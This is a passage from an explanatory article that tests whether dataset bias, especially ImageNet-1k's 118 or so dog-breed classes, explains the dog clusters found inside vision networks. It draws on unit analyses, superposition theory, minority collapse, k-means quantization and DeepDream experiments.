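# Dataset bias as an explanation of what clusters inside vision networks encode

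## What it means for training data to explain a cluster

A vision network is a computer program that takes in a photograph and estimates what it shows, usually by giving a probability for each label on a fixed list. Instead of writing the network's rules by hand, engineers collect labelled photographs (the training set), run them through the network many times, and use an optimisation procedure to adjust millions of internal numbers (the weights) until the outputs mostly match the labels.

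Researchers who look inside a trained vision network find parts that respond to recognisable things such as curves, fur, wheels or snouts, and these parts fall into groups. A surprising number of the groups seem to relate to dogs. DeepDream, a 2015 Google technique that exaggerates whatever a network detects in a picture, became famous for filling ordinary pictures with dog faces. The usual explanation is dataset bias, because about 12% of the classes in ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class photograph collection that many of these networks were trained on, are dog breeds.

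Dataset bias may well explain what a cluster encodes. But "the data had many dogs" and "cluster" can each mean more than one thing, and the explanation can be tested only once both are defined.

### One photograph, followed through

A network of this kind is a stack of layers, each made up of units. A unit is one neuron or, in a convolutional layer, one channel, which is a small filter that slides over the whole image and responds wherever its pattern appears. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for an image, and a layer's activation is the list of these numbers for all its units. The first layer takes pixels as input. Every later layer takes the activations of earlier ones, so its units can respond to combinations of patterns. The last layer has one output per label.

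In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) identified the four units most relevant to strawberries at a middle layer of GoogLeNet, the Google network (also called Inception) that won the ImageNet challenge in 2014. One responds to red objects, two respond to dotted or bumpy surfaces, and one responds to natural objects with a triangular outline. None of the four is specific to strawberries, but a ripe strawberry activates all of them, and later layers combine these activations with those of many other units into a high probability for the label "strawberry". An unripe strawberry, or a black-and-white photograph of a ripe one, does not activate the red unit, and GoogLeNet often misclassifies such photographs.

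Alsallakh and colleagues illustrated each unit with the nine photographs that activated it most, along with maps of the image regions responsible. These photographs all came from one collection. A different collection would have yielded different photographs, and perhaps a different description of the unit.

### What people call a cluster

A cluster may be a group of units with similar weights, meaning that they draw on the same inputs or feed the same later units, or a group of units whose activations rise and fall together over many images. Alsallakh and colleagues also used activations, to score how well a unit picks out a given group of classes. They divided the activation level that three quarters of the photographs in the group exceed by the level that three quarters of all other photographs stay below. A unit scores high if it responds strongly and consistently to the group and weakly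 to the rest. They found units that scored well for wheeled vehicles in a later layer of GoogLeNet but not in an early one. Some of the units that responded to vehicles also responded strongly to mammals, apparently because they detect a pose that both share, so a label such as "vehicle units" can be true but incomplete.

Engineers create a different sort of group before training begins. A layer may have branches, parallel paths that do not exchange information until they rejoin, and the units in one branch form a group only because of the wiring. Training data can explain at most what these units come to respond to, not why the branch exists.

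A third practice is to group images. A layer produces a list of activations for each photograph, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Photographs whose points lie close together form a cluster of images. When Alsallakh and colleagues compared GoogLeNet's responses to photographs labeled "mushroom", the photographs fell into groups of similar kinds, one of them red mushrooms, although the training labels did not distinguish these kinds.

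More recent work often uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. A feature is a weighted mixture of units, so it is not strictly a cluster of either kind. But in practice analysts describe a feature by showing the images that activate it most, so the description has all the strengths and weaknesses of a cluster of images.

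Grouping units by their weights requires photographs only to name the groups, whereas grouping images requires photographs from the start. Anything odd about those photographs then directly affects the image groups.

### How the dogs got into ImageNet-1k

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs, sorted under about 22,000 entries of WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns into a hierarchy. ImageNet-1k is the smaller subset used in the project's yearly recognition challenge. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), written by ImageNet's makers, describes how its categories were chosen. For the first challenge, in 2010, they picked 1,000 categories at random and removed obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 categories, largely because a new task required contestants to draw a box around the object, which doesn't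 work for categories such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds. The data has not changed since then.

The stated reason for including the dogs was to test fine-grained classification, which means telling apart things that look alike. The older PASCAL VOC benchmark had 20 categories, and a dog of any breed was labelled "dog". Telling two breeds of terrier apart was still harder than telling a dog from an aeroplane, which had become fairly easy. ImageNet (2012), the official site of that year's challenge, also advertised a separate contest on "120 dog sub-classes".

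*Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies*, an essay on this history, does not explain why dogs were chosen instead of birds, which earlier fine-grained datasets had used; it says only "for whatever reason". In *Hallucinating canines*, Hawranke and Scherffig suggest that cuteness may have played a part, and that kennel clubs had already standardised breeds into neat visual categories. The second suggestion is more useful because it bears on how dogs look as well as on how many there are, but it is still a conjecture about motives.

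Papers differ on how many ImageNet classes are dogs. Russakovsky and colleagues give 120 breeds. They cite Stanford Dogs, a set of 20,580 ImageNet photographs that also has 120 breeds, which Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues introduced in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*. Others have reused the Stanford count. For example, *Auxiliary Learning as a step towards Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) uses the Stanford list of 120 names to remove the dogs from ImageNet-1k. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) instead defines "Dog" as classes 151 to 268, which makes 118.

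The gap probably depends on which animals are counted as dogs. ImageNet's official class list, *browse synsets*, has separate entries for the dingo, the African hunting dog, wolves, the coyote and several foxes. A hand-made grouping in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) has 130 dog classes, presumably including some of these wild relatives. Another grouping, which appears below, has 116. The difference has little effect on the argument, since dogs' share of the classes only varies between 11.6% and 13%.

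ImageNet-1k has 1,281,167 training images, an average of 1,281 per class. Russakovsky and colleagues report a minimum of 732 and a maximum of 1,300, and *Multi-path Convolutional Neural Networks for Complex Image Classification* (2015) adds that most classes have the maximum. So no dog breed can have many more photographs than a typical class of objects, such as teapots or tractors. Hawranke and Scherffig write that five of the ten largest categories are dogs, with the Yorkshire terrier first. That ranking means little because most classes tie at 1,300 images, so the top ten depends on how the ties are broken.

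*What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (Wen, Lekkala and colleagues, 2022) lists 116 dog classes with 145,273 training photographs, or 11.3% of ImageNet's training set. That is about 1,250 per class, slightly below the dataset's average. Its eight cat classes hold 10,400 photographs, exactly 1,300 each. Dogs outnumber cats by roughly fourteen to one in both photographs and classes, so the imbalance comes entirely from the number of classes.

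The main difficulty with the dog example is that "ImageNet has many dogs" combines two facts, that many of the photographs show dogs and that the labels divide dogs very finely. The fineness of the labels, or label granularity, need not vary with the number of photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues separated the two when they built a later task, on finding every object in a scene, by merging the breeds into a single "dog" class and reusing many of the same photographs. In ImageNet-1k as published, however, the two vary together, so nobody can separate their effects by studying a network trained on it in the ordinary way.

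### The other set of photographs

To form or illustrate clusters, a researcher has to run a set of images, called the analysis set, through the trained network. The analysis set can be unrelated to the training set. For example, a network trained on photographs of buildings will still produce activations for a photograph of a poodle.

The analysis set is very often ImageNet's own validation set, as it was for the strawberry units. Its 50,000 photographs are separate from the training photographs, and ImageNet removed duplicates to keep them so. A fair test of accuracy requires this separation, but it does not remove the skew, because the validation set has the same 1,000 classes, with 50 photographs each. If 118 of the classes are dogs, then 5,900 of the photographs are of dogs, or 11.8%. This is the base rate of dogs, their share of the whole set.

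A cluster of 100 validation photographs with 12 dogs has about as many dogs as a random sample of the same size. A cluster with 59 dogs has five times the base rate, and this ratio is the cluster's enrichment for dogs. A reader who sees only the count cannot tell whether dogs are overrepresented.

Even high enrichment can mislead an analyst about what a unit does. Suppose a unit responds to shaggy texture of any kind. In a collection where dogs far outnumber other shaggy things, the nine photographs that activate it most strongly may all show dogs, and an analyst could reasonably call it a "dog unit". With a collection of musk oxen, rugs and a few dogs, the analyst would give the unit another name, even though the network was the same.

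### Five explanations of a dog cluster

At least five accounts can explain why a group inside a network appears to be about dogs. They are compatible, and several are probably true of a network trained on ImageNet-1k. But they predict different results if a single thing is changed and the rest is held fixed.

Most people who say that training data explains a cluster have frequency in mind. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* compares the network to a person who has seen dogs for 12% of their waking life. Training reduces the total error over the training set, and common subjects make up more of that total. If frequency explains the dog cluster, then cutting the photographs of each breed to a tenth, while keeping every breed label, should shrink it. Merging the breed labels should make little difference.

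Label granularity, or how finely the labels divide a category, could also explain a cluster. A network that only has to output "dog" can rely on fur and a muzzle, whereas one that has to name the breed needs detectors for ear shape, coat and snout length. With 118 breeds, it has 6,903 pairs to tell apart. Hawranke and Scherffig combine this explanation with frequency, saying that the networks had to distinguish a Yorkshire terrier from other breeds and were also trained on proportionally more dogs than other objects. Both explanations may be correct, but the effect of granularity can be tested separately by keeping every dog photograph, replacing all the breed names with "dog", and retraining the network. If granularity matters, the cluster should lose units or internal detail.

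A third possibility depends less on the dataset's proportions than on how much dogs look alike. Khosla and colleagues point out that the basset hound and the bloodhound, for example, have very similar faces and differ mainly in colour. Alsallakh and colleagues found that AlexNet, which won the 2012 challenge, separated dogs from other classes but frequently confused one type of dog with another. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, a network that had to sort photographs into ten broad groups put 97.7% of the dogs in the right one. A network that had to name the exact class, out of 253, was right for only 63.6% of the dogs, the lowest figure of the ten groups. The number of breeds must account for some of that, but probably not all of it, since the same network reached only 65.1% on monkeys, which had just 13 classes.

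*From ImageNet to Image Classification* counts 172 classes of devices, well above its count for dogs. Yet Alsallakh and colleagues found no unit in GoogLeNet whose responses set devices apart as a group, which they attributed to the variety within the category. The comparison is loose because the two papers may define "device" differently, but it still counts against any version of the frequency or granularity account in which the number of images or labels is enough to produce a cluster. If visual likeness explains the clusters, dogs should form one even in a network whose training set had no more dogs, and no finer dog labels, than it had of anything else. A visually mixed category should stay scattered even with 118 labels and 145,000 photographs.

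The architecture may also produce the group. If a layer has branches, the units in each can specialise because the branches do not share information during training, and a dataset full of dogs then only determines what one branch specialises in. On this account, the same design trained on buildings should develop a group in the same place that responds to something other than dogs. A network without branches trained on ImageNet-1k should have units that respond to dogs, but they should not gather in one part of the layer. This explanation applies to clusters of units and does little to explain why photographs of dogs lie close together.

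The last possible explanation is that the analyst's choice of photographs makes a group look like a dog cluster when it isn't one. To test this, the analyst can keep the network fixed and change the analysis set, for example to one in which 1% of the images show dogs. If the group seemed to respond to dogs only because of the original sample, it will now show about 1% dogs or fill up with other shaggy animals. If it does respond to dogs, it will still pick out the few that remain, and its enrichment will stay high. This is by far the easiest of the five predictions to check, since it requires no retraining. It also makes sense to check it first, because if the analysis set is responsible, there may be no dog cluster for the other four to explain.

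## Theory of how frequent subjects gain room in a network

The frequency and granularity explanations both assume that whatever adds most to the error during training ends up with most of the network's units. Calculating how much dogs add to the error takes only arithmetic, but it is much harder to show that subjects that add more error get more units. Theorists have shown this only for models far simpler than an image classifier.

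### Dogs' share of the training loss

Training reduces an error called the loss. For one photograph, the usual loss (cross-entropy) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.693. The training loss is the average over all the photographs.

Suppose a fraction p of the photographs show dogs, and the average loss on a dog photograph is r times the average on the others. Dogs then account for pr / (pr + 1 − p) of the total loss. If 12% of the photographs show dogs, their share of the loss is 12% when r = 1 and 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.88), or 29%, when r = 3. A ratio of 3 is not extreme, since it would hold if the network gave the right label a probability of 0.9 for a typical teapot and 0.73 for a typical terrier. For dogs to make up half the loss, r would have to be about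 7.3.

Dogs' share of the total loss changes during training. At the start, the network gives all 1,000 labels about the same probability, so every photograph has a loss of about 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) and dogs account for 12% of the total, the same as their share of the photographs. Their share of the loss grows if the network learns the easy classes quickly but keeps confusing terrier breeds with one another.

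The same logarithms show how much of the dog loss comes from the fineness of the labels. A network that recognises every dog but guesses among the 118 breeds has a loss of 4.8 per dog photograph. Recognising the dog has therefore removed 2.1 of the original 6.9, and the breed accounts for the rest. Merging the breeds into one label would remove that 4.8 without changing any photographs. Guessing among the eight cat classes gives a loss of 2.1 per cat photograph, and cats make up only 0.8% of the photographs. Over the whole training set, telling dog breeds apart can therefore reduce the loss about 34 times as much as telling the cat classes apart, because there are about 15 times as many dog photographs and the finer division makes the loss on each 2.3 times as large.

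A subject can account for a large share of the loss without gaining a large share of the units. One fur detector can serve all 118 breeds, so dogs could account for 29% of the loss and still need few units of their own. Some of the loss may also be impossible to remove, since a mislabelled photograph produces a high loss whatever units the network has.

### Features that share too few dimensions

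To explain how loss determines the room a subject gets, a theory needs some limit on room. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies a small model with such a limit. A feature here means a property of the input, such as a floppy ear, that a network might represent as a direction in the space of activations. The model's input is a list of n features, each of which is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it. Its loss is the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by the importance of the feature, which the researchers set by hand. The paper illustrates importance with ImageNet, where a floppy-ear detector might be one of the most useful features a network could have because telling dogs apart is such a large part of the task.

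The model has separate settings for how often a feature occurs and how much it matters, which roughly match the number of photographs and the fineness of the labels. Leaving out a rare feature adds a loss of about importance times frequency, divided by three, so doubling either has the same effect. Including the feature also adds loss if its direction is not perpendicular to those of other features, because when one feature is active, the model's reconstruction of the others changes too. This interference does little harm if the features seldom occur together.

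When a network has two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, the number it can represent depends on how often the features are active. If they are always active, each of the two most important has its own dimension and the other three are not represented. If each is absent 80% of the time, the four most important fit as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. If each is absent 90% of the time, all five fit, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues use the term "superposition" for storing more features than there are dimensions.

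In another experiment, they isolated the effect of frequency by giving all five features equal importance, making each active 5% of the time, and then varying how often one of them occurred. When it occurred more often, the other four moved away and left it more room. When it became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the arrangement changed from a pentagon to two opposite pairs, and the rare feature got no room. This shows clearly that frequency alone can determine how much room a feature gets, and that the change can be abrupt. However, these results describe the best arrangement, which training often missed, so the researchers had to fit each model several times and keep the one with the lowest loss. In a network trained only once, the room a subject gets may depend partly on the random starting weights.

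Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, analyzed the same model for 10,000 features of equal importance and unequal frequency. As they widened the model, it began to represent features roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most frequent. Above a critical width, it represented every feature. That width grows in proportion to E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. For 10,000 features with ten active at once, the expression is about 69, up to a constant factor, so the model needs far fewer dimensions than features. Even above the critical width, frequent features occupied more dimensions and suffered less interference. Their direction vectors were also slightly shorter, so measuring room by vector length would reverse the order.

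If this carries over to vision networks, a narrow network trained on a dog-heavy dataset would lose some rarer subjects altogether, whereas a wide one would keep them but give dogs more room. Features can also drop out for reasons other than rarity. When Guo and colleagues gave every feature the same frequency, narrow models still represented some and discarded others. They also tested only moderately uneven frequencies. In the case they illustrate, the most common feature was about six times as frequent as the rarest, while ImageNet-1k has fourteen times as many dogs as cats. Most of their analysis treats features as independent, which the parts of a dog are not.

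Elhage and colleagues studied features that occur together, such as fur, ears and eyes in animals, or corners, windows and doors in buildings. They trained a model with ten dimensions on two bundles of ten features. Features within each bundle took perpendicular directions, so the overlap was between features from different bundles. By analogy, an image network short of room might have units that respond to both muzzles and windows, rather than a block of units devoted to dogs. Features that never occur together, which mostly includes the marks of different breeds, tended to take opposite directions. The theory therefore offers a reason why dogs could take up many directions, but doesn't explain why dog units would lie next to each other.

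*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to single units. Its model assumes that a few features are very important and that importance falls off as a power law. The most important features get units nearly to themselves, and the rest share units. The model predicts that as networks grow, more units will have a close counterpart in an independently trained network, but these units will make up a smaller fraction of the total. Dravid and colleagues found this in vision models of up to 5 billion parameters, where the number of units with such a counterpart grew by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 1.6 when the total number of units doubled.

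That supports the general picture of limited room but does not settle what fills it. Their "importance" combines how frequent a feature is, how predictive it is, and how relevant it is to the task, so the question about dogs remains open. They also matched vision units on 50,000 generated images spread evenly over the ImageNet-1k labels, so any count of dog units from those matches would inherit ImageNet's skew. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds that a layer's width does not determine which features get room in it, and that an apparent allocation can be an artefact of the method used to recover the features.

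The largest difference between these toy models and a real classifier is that the toy models are given their features, while a classifier has to learn to detect features such as floppy ears from pixels. The toy models are also trained to reconstruct their input, whereas a classifier can discard anything that does not help it predict the labels. Elhage and colleagues themselves call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

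Some experimental evidence also suggests that more photographs alone do little to change what a network learns. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image networks to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape, while showing them only some of the combinations. Extra images of the same combinations did not improve accuracy on unseen ones, but adding more colours, shapes and combinations did. The activations for an object came close to the sum of a part for its colour and a part for its shape only with this added variety. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment measures how a network organises properties rather than how many units represent them, but it fits the idea that adding a new breed changes a network more than adding another thousand photographs of a breed already in the training data.

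### When rare classes merge

Another line of theory starts from the last layer, where the labels have their most direct effect. In this layer each class has a weight vector, and the network chooses the class whose vector best matches the photograph's activations. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, simplified the problem by ignoring the earlier layers. In their model, the activations for each training photograph can take any value, subject to a cap on their average squared length. The weight vectors have a similar cap. These caps represent the effect of weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights.

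They proved that when all classes have the same number of photographs, every photograph of a class ends up at a single point, and the points for the different classes lie at equal angles to one another. The cosine of the angle between any two of K classes is −1/(K − 1). With 1,000 classes the cosine is about −0.001, so the angle is practically a right angle. Researchers had already seen this pattern, known as neural collapse, in networks trained for a long time on balanced data.

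For ImageNet-1k, whose classes are nearly equal in size, the result implies that two terrier breeds end up as far apart as a terrier and a teapot, so the last layer has 118 tight breed clusters and no dog cluster. Activations in the model can take any value, so how much two photographs look alike has no effect. In real networks it does have an effect, as AlexNet's tendency to confuse dogs with other dogs shows. Still, the model gives label granularity a precise meaning. A thousand equally spaced classes span 999 dimensions, and the breeds span 118 of them, but they would span only one if they all had the label "dog".

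The symmetry breaks when classes differ in size. Fang and colleagues considered a group of equally large classes and a group of equally small ones, with R as the ratio of the large size to the small. As R rises, the weight vectors of the small classes move closer together, and beyond some threshold they become identical. The network then gives all the small classes the same probability on any given photograph. Fang and colleagues named this minority collapse. It happens because the large classes dominate the average loss, so spreading them apart reduces the loss more than keeping the small ones distinct. The theorem covers only the limit as R goes to infinity. The evidence for a finite threshold comes from solving the model numerically and from training networks.

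The training used two datasets of ten classes each, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), with some classes cut down. The small classes did merge in two standard network designs, though sometimes at an enormous imbalance. When ResNet18, one of the designs, was trained with seven large classes, full collapse came on CIFAR10 when the large classes were 5,000 times the size of the small ones, which left one photograph in each small class. On FashionMNIST it came at a ratio of 3,000, which left two. Stronger weight decay brought the collapse on earlier.

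Minority collapse therefore cannot explain much about ordinary ImageNet-1k networks. It depends on the sizes of individual classes, not the total number of dog photographs, and the largest ImageNet-1k class has only 1.8 times as many photographs as the smallest. The result would become relevant if someone merged the breeds into a single dog class, which would be more than a hundred times as large as any other. That ratio might still be too small, because the threshold in the model rises with the number of small classes, and there would be nearly 900 of them. Collections that nobody has balanced, such as images gathered from the web, are a more natural place to look for minority collapse.

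Fang and colleagues also tried to remedy this by repeating the photographs of the small classes during training. In the model, showing a photograph ten times has the same effect as adding nine new ones, and enough repetition restores the equal angles. In one FashionMNIST test with R = 1,000, repetition raised accuracy on the small classes from 20% to 57%. But the highest rate of repetition, which would have equalised the classes, never gave the best result. The geometry of the last layer depends on how much weight each class has in the loss, but recognising new photographs also requires variety, which copies do not add.

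### What k-means finds in any skewed collection

When an analyst groups photographs by their activations, the grouping itself favours common subjects, even if the network's training did not.

The usual grouping method is k-means. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres to minimise the average squared distance from each photograph's point to its nearest centre. Photographs that share a nearest centre form a cluster. *Quantizing Multiple Sources to a Common Cluster Center* (2020) sets out the known law that, when there are many centres in a space of d dimensions, the best centres have a density proportional to the density of the data raised to the power d/(d + 2).

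The exponent d/(d + 2) follows from a short argument like the one in *Asymptotics for Optimal Empirical Quantization of Measures* (2024). Let f be the local density of the data and g the local density of centres. The typical distance to the nearest centre scales as g^(−1/d), so the squared distance scales as g^(−2/d), and the total error is the sum of f · g^(−2/d) over the space. For a fixed number of centres, this total is lowest when moving a centre no longer reduces it. This requires f · g^(−2/d − 1) to be the same everywhere, so g is proportional to f^(d/(d + 2)).

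In one dimension the exponent is 1/3, so crowded regions get a far smaller share of the centres than of the data. The exponent approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows, and the distribution of centres then matches that of the data almost exactly. The last column below assumes that dogs make up 12% of the photographs and fill a region as large as all other subjects combined.

| Dimensions | Exponent | Centres in a region ten times as dense | Dogs' share of the centres |
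|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.2 times as many | 34% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 3.2 times as many | 27% |
| 10 | 0.83 | 6.8 times as many | 16% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 9.6 times as many | 12.4% |

If an analyst runs k-means with 1,000 clusters on a layer of a vision network, using the ImageNet validation photographs, about 120 of the clusters should be dog clusters, because about 12% of the photographs show dogs. The network only has to separate dogs from other subjects and spread them out about as much as it spreads the others. It need not treat dogs specially. If 1% of the photographs showed dogs, the same network would yield about ten dog clusters.

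The proviso about spread matters more than the high exponent suggests. In many dimensions, the formula makes the number of centres a category gets nearly proportional to its number of photographs times the square of its spread. If the activations for dogs were half the usual distance from one another, dogs would get about 3% of the centres. At one and a half times the usual distance, they would get 23%. The share of dog clusters therefore carries some information about the network, but only when compared with the base rate. A share well above 12% would suggest that training has moved the activations for different breeds further apart.

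The law is only approximate in practice because it describes the limit of infinitely many centres. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest centre takes 2 to the power 1,000 times as many centres, but analysts use a few hundred or a few thousand. The law also assumes that the data have a density in the full space, and in the formal statement in *Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences* (2026), only the part of the data with such a density counts. Activations may lie close to a curved surface of much lower dimension. In that case, the relevant d would plausibly be the surface's dimension, and d = 10 would give an exponent of 0.83. The law also concerns the best possible centres, and *Theoretical Aspects of the SOM Algorithm* (2007) notes that the algorithm is sure to reach these only in one dimension. The percentages are therefore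 a baseline to check by simulation, for example by running k-means again after removing most of the dogs.

Other grouping methods have other baselines. If every centre has to stand for the same number of photographs, the centres follow the density of the data in any number of dimensions, and dogs get 12% of them whatever their spread. Hierarchical k-means works against the skew by clustering the photographs, then clustering the resulting centres, and so on. *Automated data curation for self-supervised learning in underwater acoustic analysis* (2025) describes how Vo and colleagues proposed it in 2024 for web images, where a few subjects are very common and sampling from ordinary k-means clusters does not even them out. *MarineSet* (2026) applies it to underwater recordings, using 6,000 clusters at the first level, then 400, 40 and 10, to approach an even spread over all the kinds of sound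 in the collection. Each pass applies the exponent again. In ten dimensions, the exponent is 0.83 after one pass and 0.48 after four, so a region ten times as dense would get three times as many centres instead of seven.

In sparse autoencoders, a feature's frequency also affects which unit learns it. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) analyses a version in which each unit has a target for how often it should be active. A feature that occurs with frequency f tends to go to a unit whose target lies between f and roughly the square root of f. Taken literally, this means that a general dog feature, present in 12% of the photographs, would suit units with targets between 12% and 35%, and a single breed, present in 0.1%, would suit targets between 0.1% and 3%. An analyst might therefore find many breed features and no dog feature by setting all the targets low, and the reverse in the same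 network by setting them high. The analysis uses idealised data and was intended for language models, so the exact ranges may not hold for images.

A cluster may have no effect on the network's output even if sampling skew cannot explain it. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, point out that a layer can separate two groups of inputs while a later layer maps both to the same output. For example, a network trained to label all dogs simply "dog" could still represent poodles and huskies separately in a middle layer. K-means would find both clusters there, even though the difference between them did not affect the output.

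## Dogs in DeepDream and the counts behind them

The best-known argument that ImageNet's dogs shape what vision networks encode comes from DeepDream. People noticed dog heads all over its pictures, looked up how many dogs the training set contained, and concluded that the training set was the cause. The strength of that conclusion depends on how DeepDream makes its pictures, since it doesn't count units or group photographs.

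### How the algorithm changes a picture

Alexander Mordvintsev, a Google engineer, discovered the effect in May 2015 while trying to make a network add detail to photographs. He told Bailey for *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years* (2019) that the network added different detail from what he expected. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka described the method in *Inceptionism* in June 2015 and released the code two weeks later with a second post, *DeepDream* (2015).

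DeepDream adjusts a photograph while keeping the network's weights fixed, the reverse of ordinary training. The user picks a photograph and a layer, and the program runs the photograph through the network as far as that layer. It then computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the layer's activations (the gradient), changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activations, and repeats.

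In a copy of the released notebook, Jovian's *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, the program raises the layer's activations by maximising their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. In practice, the code pushes each activation upwards in proportion to its current value, so an activation of 20 gets ten times the push of an activation of 2. The patterns that the network already detects most strongly therefore grow the fastest. If a cloud looks a little like a bird, the first step makes it look more like one, which raises the bird-related activations and strengthens the next push.

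The program works on the photograph at four sizes, each 1.4 times as wide as the one before. It starts with the smallest, about 36% of the original width, and takes ten steps. Then it enlarges the detail it has added, lays it over the next size up and takes ten more steps, repeating this until it reaches full size. Each step changes a pixel's colour values by 1.5 on average, on a scale of 0 to 255. Users can also feed the result back in, slightly enlarged, as often as they like. After enough rounds the original photograph no longer matters, and starting from random noise works as well.

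### From the pictures to the training set

In an early example, Mordvintsev and colleagues turned an image of a cloudy sky into creatures they named "Admiral Dog", "Pig-Snail", "Camel-Bird" and "Dog-Fish". They explained the animals by noting that the network was "trained mostly on images of animals". Once the code was public, people ran it on images of many other subjects, including presidents and pizza. Kill Screen found dogs, slugs and eyes throughout the results, and Slate's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Bananas?* (2015) observed that even the individual dog and eyeball seemed the same each time.

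Slate attributed some of this sameness to archetypes drawn from across the internet. A simpler explanation is that the notebook used one network, GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, and one default layer. *Deepdream/Inceptionism* (Tyka, 2015) listed seven websites that would run DeepDream on anyone's pictures. If most users kept the defaults, their thousands of pictures full of dogs are evidence about only one network.

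Commentators soon traced the dogs in DeepDream's images to its training data. Rhizome, a digital art organisation, followed a Reddit user's tip to ImageNet and then to the 2012 challenge, which included an extra contest on 120 dog breeds. The Neurocritic (2015), a blog, cited Josh Nimoy's confirmation that the training set was full of dogs, birds and pagodas. According to *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies*, an ImageNet co-author also attributed the dogs to how many of them were in the dataset.

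The co-author explains the dogs by their frequency, but others used the same fact to explain them by the granularity of the labels. Mordvintsev told Bailey that the 120 breed categories take up much of the network's capacity. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) similarly argues that DeepDream's pictures reflect the distinctions a network has to make, and *Deep Convolutional Networks as Models of Generalization and Blending Within Visual Creativity* (2016) emphasises the fine division into breeds.

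### Networks trained on places, cars and album covers

If the training data caused the dogs, a network trained on different images should produce different things. The clearest comparison comes from rrshaban, a blogger at Swarthmore College, who ran DeepDream on a view of the campus, layer by layer. When GoogLeNet was trained on ImageNet, a pair of eyes appeared on a dormitory in one of the earlier layers, and dogs appeared soon after. When the same network design was trained on Places205, which contains photographs of 205 kinds of scene, the patterns also became more complex from layer to layer, but no dogs appeared.

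Mordvintsev and colleagues also started from random noise with a network trained on places and obtained architectural patterns, which no photograph could have suggested. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* reproduces pictures from networks trained on places and on cars, and these pictures contain structures from those subjects instead of dogs. KTH's *Investigation of Different Nets and Layers* extends the comparison to every layer of several networks, including one trained on flowers.

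These comparisons rule out the DeepDream algorithm and GoogLeNet's design as the source of the dogs. They are weaker evidence about what the networks can detect. rrshaban concludes that a network trained on buildings will be unable to recognise animals, but DeepDream only amplifies the strongest patterns in a layer. A places network could have a few units that respond to dogs, perhaps because dogs appear in photographs of parks, without ever producing a visible dog.

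Comparisons between networks trained on different datasets also change too much at once to show which property of ImageNet matters. Replacing ImageNet with Places205 removes the breed labels and presumably most of the dog photographs, and it replaces animals with scenes, which have quite different shapes. A more careful comparison would have required training a new network, which few people could do in 2015. In an email published by Dynamicland (2015), the writer had wanted to train on another collection to get "something other than dogs", but was held back by the amount of labelled data and computation required.

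The artist Mario Klingemann told Bailey that he trained one of his own networks on album covers, with "skull" as one of its categories, and that DeepDream then tended to turn any face into a skull. Granularity alone doesn't easily explain this, because a single skull category was enough to produce the effect. But faces already look a lot like skulls, and Klingemann didn't say how many of the covers showed skulls.

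### Why so few household objects?

People noticed the dogs in DeepDream's pictures before they noticed the dogs in the dataset. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* notes that household objects appear less often in DeepDream than creatures, buildings and vehicles do. This doesn't match the list of classes, since ImageNet-1k has more classes of devices than of dogs by the grouping cited earlier. If subjects appeared in proportion to that list, the pictures would contain a lot of equipment.

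The essay suggests that household objects may have too few parts in common. All birds have eyes and beaks, but a soccer ball, a saxophone and an umbrella share little. On this view frequency still matters, but it should be counted by visible part rather than by category. A muzzle detector could be useful for most of the roughly 145,000 dog photographs, while a detector for the bell of a saxophone would be useful for about 1,300. Eyes must be more common still, since other animals have them too, which would explain why DeepDream puts eyes all over its images.

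A team in the 2012 contest, quoted by Rhizome, found that heads were the easiest part of a dog to detect reliably because dogs' bodies change shape so much. The team located heads by searching for the circles of eyes and noses. It designed that detector by hand, but a network could learn to use the same pattern. This also fits the DeepDream pictures, in which dogs appear largely as faces.

The weakness of this reply is that it can excuse almost any mismatch. If a common subject fails to appear, one can always say its examples look too different, unless someone has measured how similar they are. The essay does not measure similarity and offers its explanation only as a possibility. That explanation has some independent support, since Alsallakh and colleagues did not find a device unit in GoogLeNet.

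People are another hard case for counting. The essay points out that they rarely appear in DeepDream and that ImageNet-1k has only three classes of people, which seems to support an explanation based on counts. But people also appear in photographs with other labels, and a network can learn from those too. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated pictures of dumbbells from noise, the pictures included muscular arms, perhaps because the network had never been trained on a photograph of a dumbbell without an arm. To know whether people are rare in DeepDream because they are rare in the dataset, one would have to count them in the photographs as well as in the labels. If people are common in the photographs, their rarity in DeepDream would favour an explanation based on labels over one based on frequency.

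### The layer, the photograph and the objective

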